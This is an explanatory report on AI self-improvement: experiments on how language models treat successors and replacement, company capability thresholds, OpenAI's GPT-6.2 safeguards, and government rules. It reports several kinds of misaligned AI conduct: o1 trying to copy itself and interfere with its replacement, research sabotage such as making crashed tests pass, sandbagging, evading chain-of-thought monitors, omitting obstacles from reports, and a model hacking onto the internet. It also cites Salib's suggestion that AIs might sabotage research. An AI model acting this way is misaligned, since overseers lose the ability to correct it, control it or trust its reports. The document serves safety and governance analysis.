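A more capable successor is also hard to check because its maker can't fully simulate it. If it could, it would have little need for the successor. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) surveys mathematical work on how an agent could justify trusting such a successor. Some of this work proves that idealised agents preserve their goals under certain conditions, but nobody knows how well the results apply to language models that revise themselves many times.

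### What models choose in experiments

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, asked models directly about successors. In one scenario, the model has built a much more capable successor on its operator's instructions and is about to retire, with a backup kept. The model can make the successor a continuation of itself, have it put the old model's instructions above the operator's, or have it follow the operator. Five openly available models chose to have the successor follow the operator 96% of the time on average.

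Hao and Ho then trained versions of these models on statements about what "I" refers to. The statements contained no preferences or intentions. The training changed the answers a great deal when the successor could count as the same "I":

| What the model learned to call "I" | Makes the successor its continuation | Has it follow the operator |
|---|---|---|
| No added training | 4% | 96% |
| Its weights | 11% | 85% |
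| The current running process | 10% | 86% |
| Its model family | 48% | 43% |
| Its goal | 44% | 46% |
| Its preferences | 43% | 41% |

A model's view of what it is also affected whether it accepted being replaced. Models that identified with their weights approved a shutdown 74% of the time if an identical copy would take over, but 18% if an unrelated system would. Caring about survival can therefore lead a model to accept or resist a successor, depending on what it thinks has to survive.

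The 96% figure is less reassuring given the results of another scenario, which did not include the option of following the operator. There, the models without added training chose to give the successor their own preferences in about 98% of answers. All the questions were hypothetical and multiple-choice, and Hao and Ho trained each version only once, so the models' answers may not predict what they would do with real control over a successor.

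Such questions can also make it obvious which answer the developers would prefer, and a model could give that answer for that reason. For example, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) asks whether a model would give its successor the developers' goals or its own goals disguised as the developers'.

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six models a limited ability to change themselves. Each could rewrite its own system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation, and decide when to stop. Stroganov asked the models to improve themselves in some runs and to make themselves happier in others, and gave them no goal in the rest. Across 54 runs, the choice of model generally mattered more than the instruction. Two Claude models chose to stop in every run, Opus 4.5 usually within three rounds, while GPT‑4o chose to stop in only one of its nine runs.

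This is some evidence against a uniform drive to self-improve, but an AI has far less to gain from rewriting a prompt than from building a better model. Values such as honesty and curiosity kept appearing in the prompts, even in a run of 101 rounds. An AI could learn little from that about whether its goals would survive retraining, because the weights never changed and Stroganov measured the content of the prompts, not how the models behaved.

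Other tests show how models react to being replaced. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o1 occasionally tried to copy itself and interfere with its replacement after researchers gave it a strong goal and let it discover that it would soon be replaced. In *Existential Indifference* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 wrote calmly about its own end, even when the prompt ruled out any successor. A calm answer is weak evidence of how a model would act, because training also shapes how models talk about themselves.

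### Building a successor because someone asked

None of these experiments gave a model real control over the system that would replace it. However, companies already give models parts of the work of building successors, and the models generally do what they are asked. Claude Sonnet 5, for instance, trained an early version of a slightly more capable model to correct that version's faults because researchers had given it the task. It could do this without wanting a successor or having any view about one.

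The most serious limit on applying Salib's argument to AI research at companies is that it concerns systems that pursue their own goals. He says in a footnote that people could also improve AI using systems that have no awareness of their goals, and he calls this a serious danger. An agent asked to speed up a calculation may not know which model will use the result. If one model refused to help, the company could retrain it or use another. An AI's reluctance would therefore do little to slow research unless most available models shared it and it survived attempts to train it away.

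A model with no interest in its successor isn't necessarily safe to use for this work, since it can pass on faults without intending to. A model that did care about its successor could also do the work badly on purpose or try to give the new model its own goals. Salib suggests that AIs afraid of more capable systems might spoil researchers' data, add bugs to their code and produce false results that lead to dead ends. He thinks this sabotage might even keep people from building a dangerous superintelligence. But the company developing the AI could then no longer trust its research, including its safety research.

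An AI that feared a more capable successor could instead cooperate openly with people. *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* suggests that weaker AIs would have a reason to help people solve alignment and slow the race to superintelligence, because a misaligned superintelligence would threaten both people and the weaker AIs. Their interests would coincide only until someone learned how to choose a successor's goals. An AI whose goals differed from people's would then want the successor to share the AI's goals.

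## Whether the ability needs a safety threshold of its own

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's safety policy requires stronger safeguards. Several AI companies have set one for building AI, alongside their thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks. It differs from the others because improving training code does not in itself hurt anyone.

### From "AI development" to self-improvement

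*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023) lists nine dangerous capabilities that developers should test for, including "AI development". A model with this capability might build a dangerous AI system from scratch, adapt an existing one to be better at dangerous tasks, or make people who build such systems more productive. Staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic helped write the paper, and all three companies later set thresholds for the ability.

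Shevlane and colleagues were mainly worried about what a model could build, but the companies have since come to worry also about losing control of their own research. OpenAI says it published its first policy, in December 2023, well before models had come near the policy's upper levels. That version placed self-improvement under "model autonomy", together with a model's ability to survive and copy itself outside the company. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* makes self-improvement one of three main categories, next to biological and chemical capabilities and cybersecurity. OpenAI's reason is that self-improvement could bring useful capabilities sooner but also "create new challenges for human control of AI systems".

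Not every company followed. Meta's first framework, from February 2025, covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

### Assistants, speed and replacement

The policies use three different yardsticks: how much AI helps researchers, how fast research goes, and whether AI could replace the researchers.

| Policy and version | Yardstick | Trigger | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|
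| OpenAI, High (April 2025) | Help to researchers | The model is worth as much as a very good mid-career research engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher, compared with 2024 | Security controls at OpenAI's High standard |
| OpenAI, Critical (April 2025) | Replacement or speed | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
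| Anthropic (February 2026) | Replacement or speed, in AI and other key fields | AI fully automates or dramatically accelerates the work of large, top-tier research teams | A public account of the risk and the safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration (September 2025) | Speed | AI has made AI progress substantially faster, for example twice the 2020–2024 rate | Stronger security, and a safety case for large-scale internal use |
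| Google DeepMind, automation (September 2025) | Replacement | AI can do the work of any Google team that improves AI algorithms, at about the same total cost | Still stronger security, and a safety case for large-scale internal use |
| Amazon (February 2025) | Replacement | AI replaces human researchers and fully automates the development of frontier models that pose severe risks | No release without adequate safeguards |

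A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind rates security on a five-level scale from the research institute RAND. DeepMind's acceleration threshold calls for roughly level 3, which should stop criminal gangs and rogue employees. Its automation threshold calls for level 4, which should stop most operations by the most capable states.

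Security is a common requirement because anyone who stole a model that is good at AI research, and had the chips to run it, would gain the equivalent of a research staff. Better security does not, however, stop a company from moving too fast for its own oversight.

The choice of measure matters a great deal. Suppose AI did 95% of the research at a company in no time and people did the rest at their usual pace. By Thorstad's bottleneck arithmetic, research could go up to twenty times faster. That would far exceed Google DeepMind's acceleration threshold, but it would not meet Amazon's, because people would still do some of the work.

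Speed is also hard to measure early enough to act on. METR, for example, could only place Anthropic's speedup on well-specified tasks between 1.3 and 3 times. A company with a threshold at a doubling could not tell from that estimate whether it had crossed it. OpenAI's fivefold threshold would be easier to recognise, but only after the speedup had lasted "several months". If that means three months, the company would already have made 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace. OpenAI acknowledges this by calling the speed condition a lagging indicator and the superhuman research scientist a leading one.

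Anthropic's policy has changed the most. Its 2024 version had one threshold for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and another for two years' worth of progress in one year. Anthropic estimated that effective training compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms, had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, so two years' growth in one would be more than a thousandfold (35 times 35).

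The February 2026 rewrite groups AI with other fields where rapid progress could upset the balance of power between states, such as energy, robotics and weapons development. Putting several kinds of automated research in one category is closer to the view that building AI is an ordinary research skill. The rewrite also weakens the consequences. Anthropic publishes regular Risk Reports and a roadmap of planned safeguards, but it no longer promises to pause development unilaterally whenever its safeguards fall short.

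### The first released model at High

OpenAI announced GPT‑6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 as its first externally released model to reach High for self-improvement. This wording does not rule out that an unreleased model reached that level earlier.

The April 2025 version of the policy defines High by how much a model helps OpenAI's researchers. GeekWeek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* describes the level similarly, saying the model can propose improvements to code, training or architecture on its own but still needs human supervision. OpenAI's five tests measure that help only indirectly. For example, they check whether a model can debug a failed experiment or speed up a small training run, but not how much more a researcher gets done with its help.

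The tests also change. A year earlier, OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 System Card* listed four tests for self-improvement. One asked models to reproduce code changes that OpenAI employees had made, another to replicate published AI papers, and a third to explain problems that had held up OpenAI's projects. Only the fourth, MLE-Bench, was among the five used in November 2026, and it had been revised. Replacing tests that have become too easy is reasonable, but it makes it harder for outsiders to see how quickly models approached the threshold.

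It will be even harder to see models approach the next threshold, Critical, at which OpenAI has said it would halt development. OpenAI's GPT‑6.2 card includes evaluations for Critical in biology and cybersecurity, but its self-improvement evaluations are only for High.

### Corrupted research and unauthorised copies

OpenAI describes two ways a model at this level could cause severe harm. One is by corrupting research. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says a model could alter test code or results, write unsuitable training data, put vulnerabilities into research software or mislead researchers about their experiments. The corrupted work might look normal and do no harm at the time.

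For example, an agent tidying up a safety test might change it so that a crashed run counts as a pass. A reviewer sees a small improvement, because the test no longer stops halfway. Months later, a new model crashes the test on the questions it would have failed, so it passes and the company releases it.

The other pathway is a model running without permission. Research agents may have chances to obtain passwords or model weights. With the weights and enough chips, an agent could start a copy of a model outside the company's monitoring.

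Neither pathway requires an intelligence explosion, or even unusual skill at AI research. A fairly ordinary programmer could make a crashed test count as a pass. The saboteur does need access to the research, and companies give models more access as they become more useful. The High threshold is therefore a guide to when these dangers become serious, but a rough one, because it measures how much the model helps and not what it is allowed to access.

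### The safeguards

With GPT‑6.2, OpenAI expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour and strengthened the containment of models during training and testing. It described the whole system the day after the release in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it goes to customers. OpenAI monitors all internal uses in which a model has access to tools. It trains frontier models without a live internet connection, inside several layers of isolation, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. OpenAI introduced much of this in the months after the break-in at Hugging Face, which convinced it that isolation alone was not enough.

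Containment directly addresses unauthorised copies. It does much less about corrupted research, because an agent needs permission to change the training code in order to improve it. To guard against corrupted research, OpenAI has to rely on good alignment, and on monitors and reviewers who notice when something is wrong.

The evidence on monitoring is not encouraging. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before they act. In some tests, GPT‑6.2 Astra was better at evading this kind of monitoring than GPT‑6 Astra, the flagship released in September. Both GPT‑6.2 models were also more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. An agent that doesn't mention why an experiment failed misleads the researcher who reads its report, even if it has no hidden goal.

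The earlier model already had some of these abilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and could sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors when asked to carry out sabotage. In most of these tests, OpenAI had told the model to evade the monitors. Across OpenAI's alignment evaluations overall, the model was less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions. The results show what the model could do if it tried, which is what matters for judging a safeguard against sabotage.

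Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for admitting that the model had reached High. He calls the extra monitoring and alignment checks "not nothing", but doesn't expect them to be enough in the situations where they would matter most.

A version of GPT‑6.2 for ordinary conversation also reached High, and GeekWeek reports that OpenAI began rolling it out to paying ChatGPT subscribers within a week. This wide release is consistent with the policy, which requires safeguards at High and a halt only at Critical.

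### What other tests would miss

The best argument for a separate threshold is that testing a builder's own skill doesn't reveal what it can build, as AlphaZero's developers illustrate. A model that did badly on a test of dangerous biology might still train a specialist model that did well. A developer that tests every model it makes can catch the specialist if its own staff had it built, but not if a customer built it on rented chips.

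Another reason is that companies often design safety rules around release, when outsiders get access to a model, but a model that is good at AI research is first used inside the company. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes how an unreleased OpenAI model, told to keep its benchmark results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them publicly. The break-in at Hugging Face also involved models that the public could not use. Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, compared such incidents to a new aeroplane on a test flight crashing onto people who weren't passengers.

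Transformer adds that a capable model could quietly sabotage research, for instance by hiding an inconvenient result. A safety review before release would then depend on research the model had already corrupted. The company therefore has to review the model before relying on it for research, and a threshold for AI research gives the company a reason to do so.

### What other thresholds already catch

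Critics can reply that every harm on this list has a more direct cause. If a successor can help make a biological weapon, the threshold for biology applies to the successor. If an agent breaks out of its test environment, it uses hacking skills, which the cybersecurity threshold covers.

GPT‑6.2 is good evidence for this reply. GPT‑6.2 Astra reached High for self-improvement and GPT‑6.2 Sol did not, but OpenAI describes its strongest safeguards as applying to both. Both had reached Critical in cybersecurity, and their safeguards were designed to cover unauthorised actions by the models as well as misuse. GPT‑6 Astra also needed safeguards for use inside the company, because of its cyber capability and its ability to act autonomously. It is hard to identify a protection that GPT‑6.2 Astra has only because of its self-improvement rating.

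That could be a coincidence of timing. OpenAI's models became excellent at hacking before they reached High at AI research, so the cybersecurity threshold triggered the safeguards first. A model that was very good at AI research but only fair at hacking would trigger them only if AI research had its own threshold. No such model is known. If skill at building AI mostly comes with general ability, as the current evidence suggests, such a model may never appear, and the separate threshold would usually add little to the others.

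The reply that other thresholds would catch a dangerous successor has a more serious gap. The biology threshold, for example, catches one only if the test works, and an AI system may have written the test, run it or graded the answers. Other thresholds can't fully replace one for AI research if that research produces the tests they depend on.

The critics' other main objection is that the ability is hard to measure. OpenAI's policy tracks a capability only if, among other things, its risk is measurable, and self-improvement meets this condition less well than the other two categories. A model that can underperform on tests without being noticed could score below the threshold even when its ability is above it. The ability may also belong to a company as a whole rather than to any one model, as both Drexler's AI services and Burtsev's model suggest.

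These objections count more against a threshold based on a single model's test scores than against having any rule. A company could base the threshold on how it does its research. It might require a safety case once AI leads half of the work on its training code, or once people no longer review changes to its safety tests. Both conditions are easier to check than whether a model is as capable as a mid-career engineer, and they are tied to the access that makes sabotage possible. They would also apply to a group of weaker models working together. But a company could keep people nominally in charge to stay below the threshold, so an auditor would have to check whether the reviewers understood what they approved.

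### What governments ask for

Public rules have begun to cover the use of models inside AI companies, but they mostly leave the thresholds to the companies.

In the European Union, the AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to meet them. Developers who follow it must assess four risks, including loss of control, and consider whether a model can automate AI research. The code doesn't set a level of that ability at which developers must act. Developers have to assess a model throughout its life, including before release, but the Act applies to models placed on the European market. According to the Act's preamble, a model used only for internal processes can fall outside the Act if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Whether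 the Act covers a research model kept in-house for years could therefore be disputed.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, deals with internal use more directly. The largest developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of these risks every three months, or on another agreed schedule. The Act defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so a fivefold acceleration in AI research would not count by itself.

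California's law also requires companies to follow the policies they publish. This gives a voluntary threshold some legal force, but a company can rewrite its policy if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. These reports would help after an agent had broken out, but they would not catch a slow loss of human understanding, which involves no incident to report.

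On 9 September, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do, and for clear criteria for when to slow or stop developing new ones, according to Arab48's *أوبن إيه آي" تحذر من مخاطر التطوير الذاتي للذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). It also said that nobody should aim for fully autonomous self-improvement before establishing that it can be done safely. Kumari's *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that company policies may have to become widely mandated standards, with outside auditors, governments or international bodies involved. A company can support such rules more easily than a pause of its own, because the rules would also bind its competitors.

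A group of Californian non-profits wants a court to go much further. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), their suit names seven companies from five groups of AI developers and seeks to bar them from developing or deploying more capable systems. It also seeks to bar AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into such systems. This second demand would draw a legal line between AI that assists researchers and AI that takes over from them. A judge who accepted it would still have to decide whether an agent is directing research when a person sets the goal and the agent chooses the experiments.

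In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues more modestly propose that companies and independent organisations, with support from governments, track how far AI has taken over AI research. Their measures include the share of research spending that goes to computing instead of staff, how researchers divide their time, and how often AI systems try to subvert the people overseeing them. A company could collect these figures without any agreement on where the threshold should be. Regulators could then see whether oversight was shrinking at a company whose models were all still rated below High.
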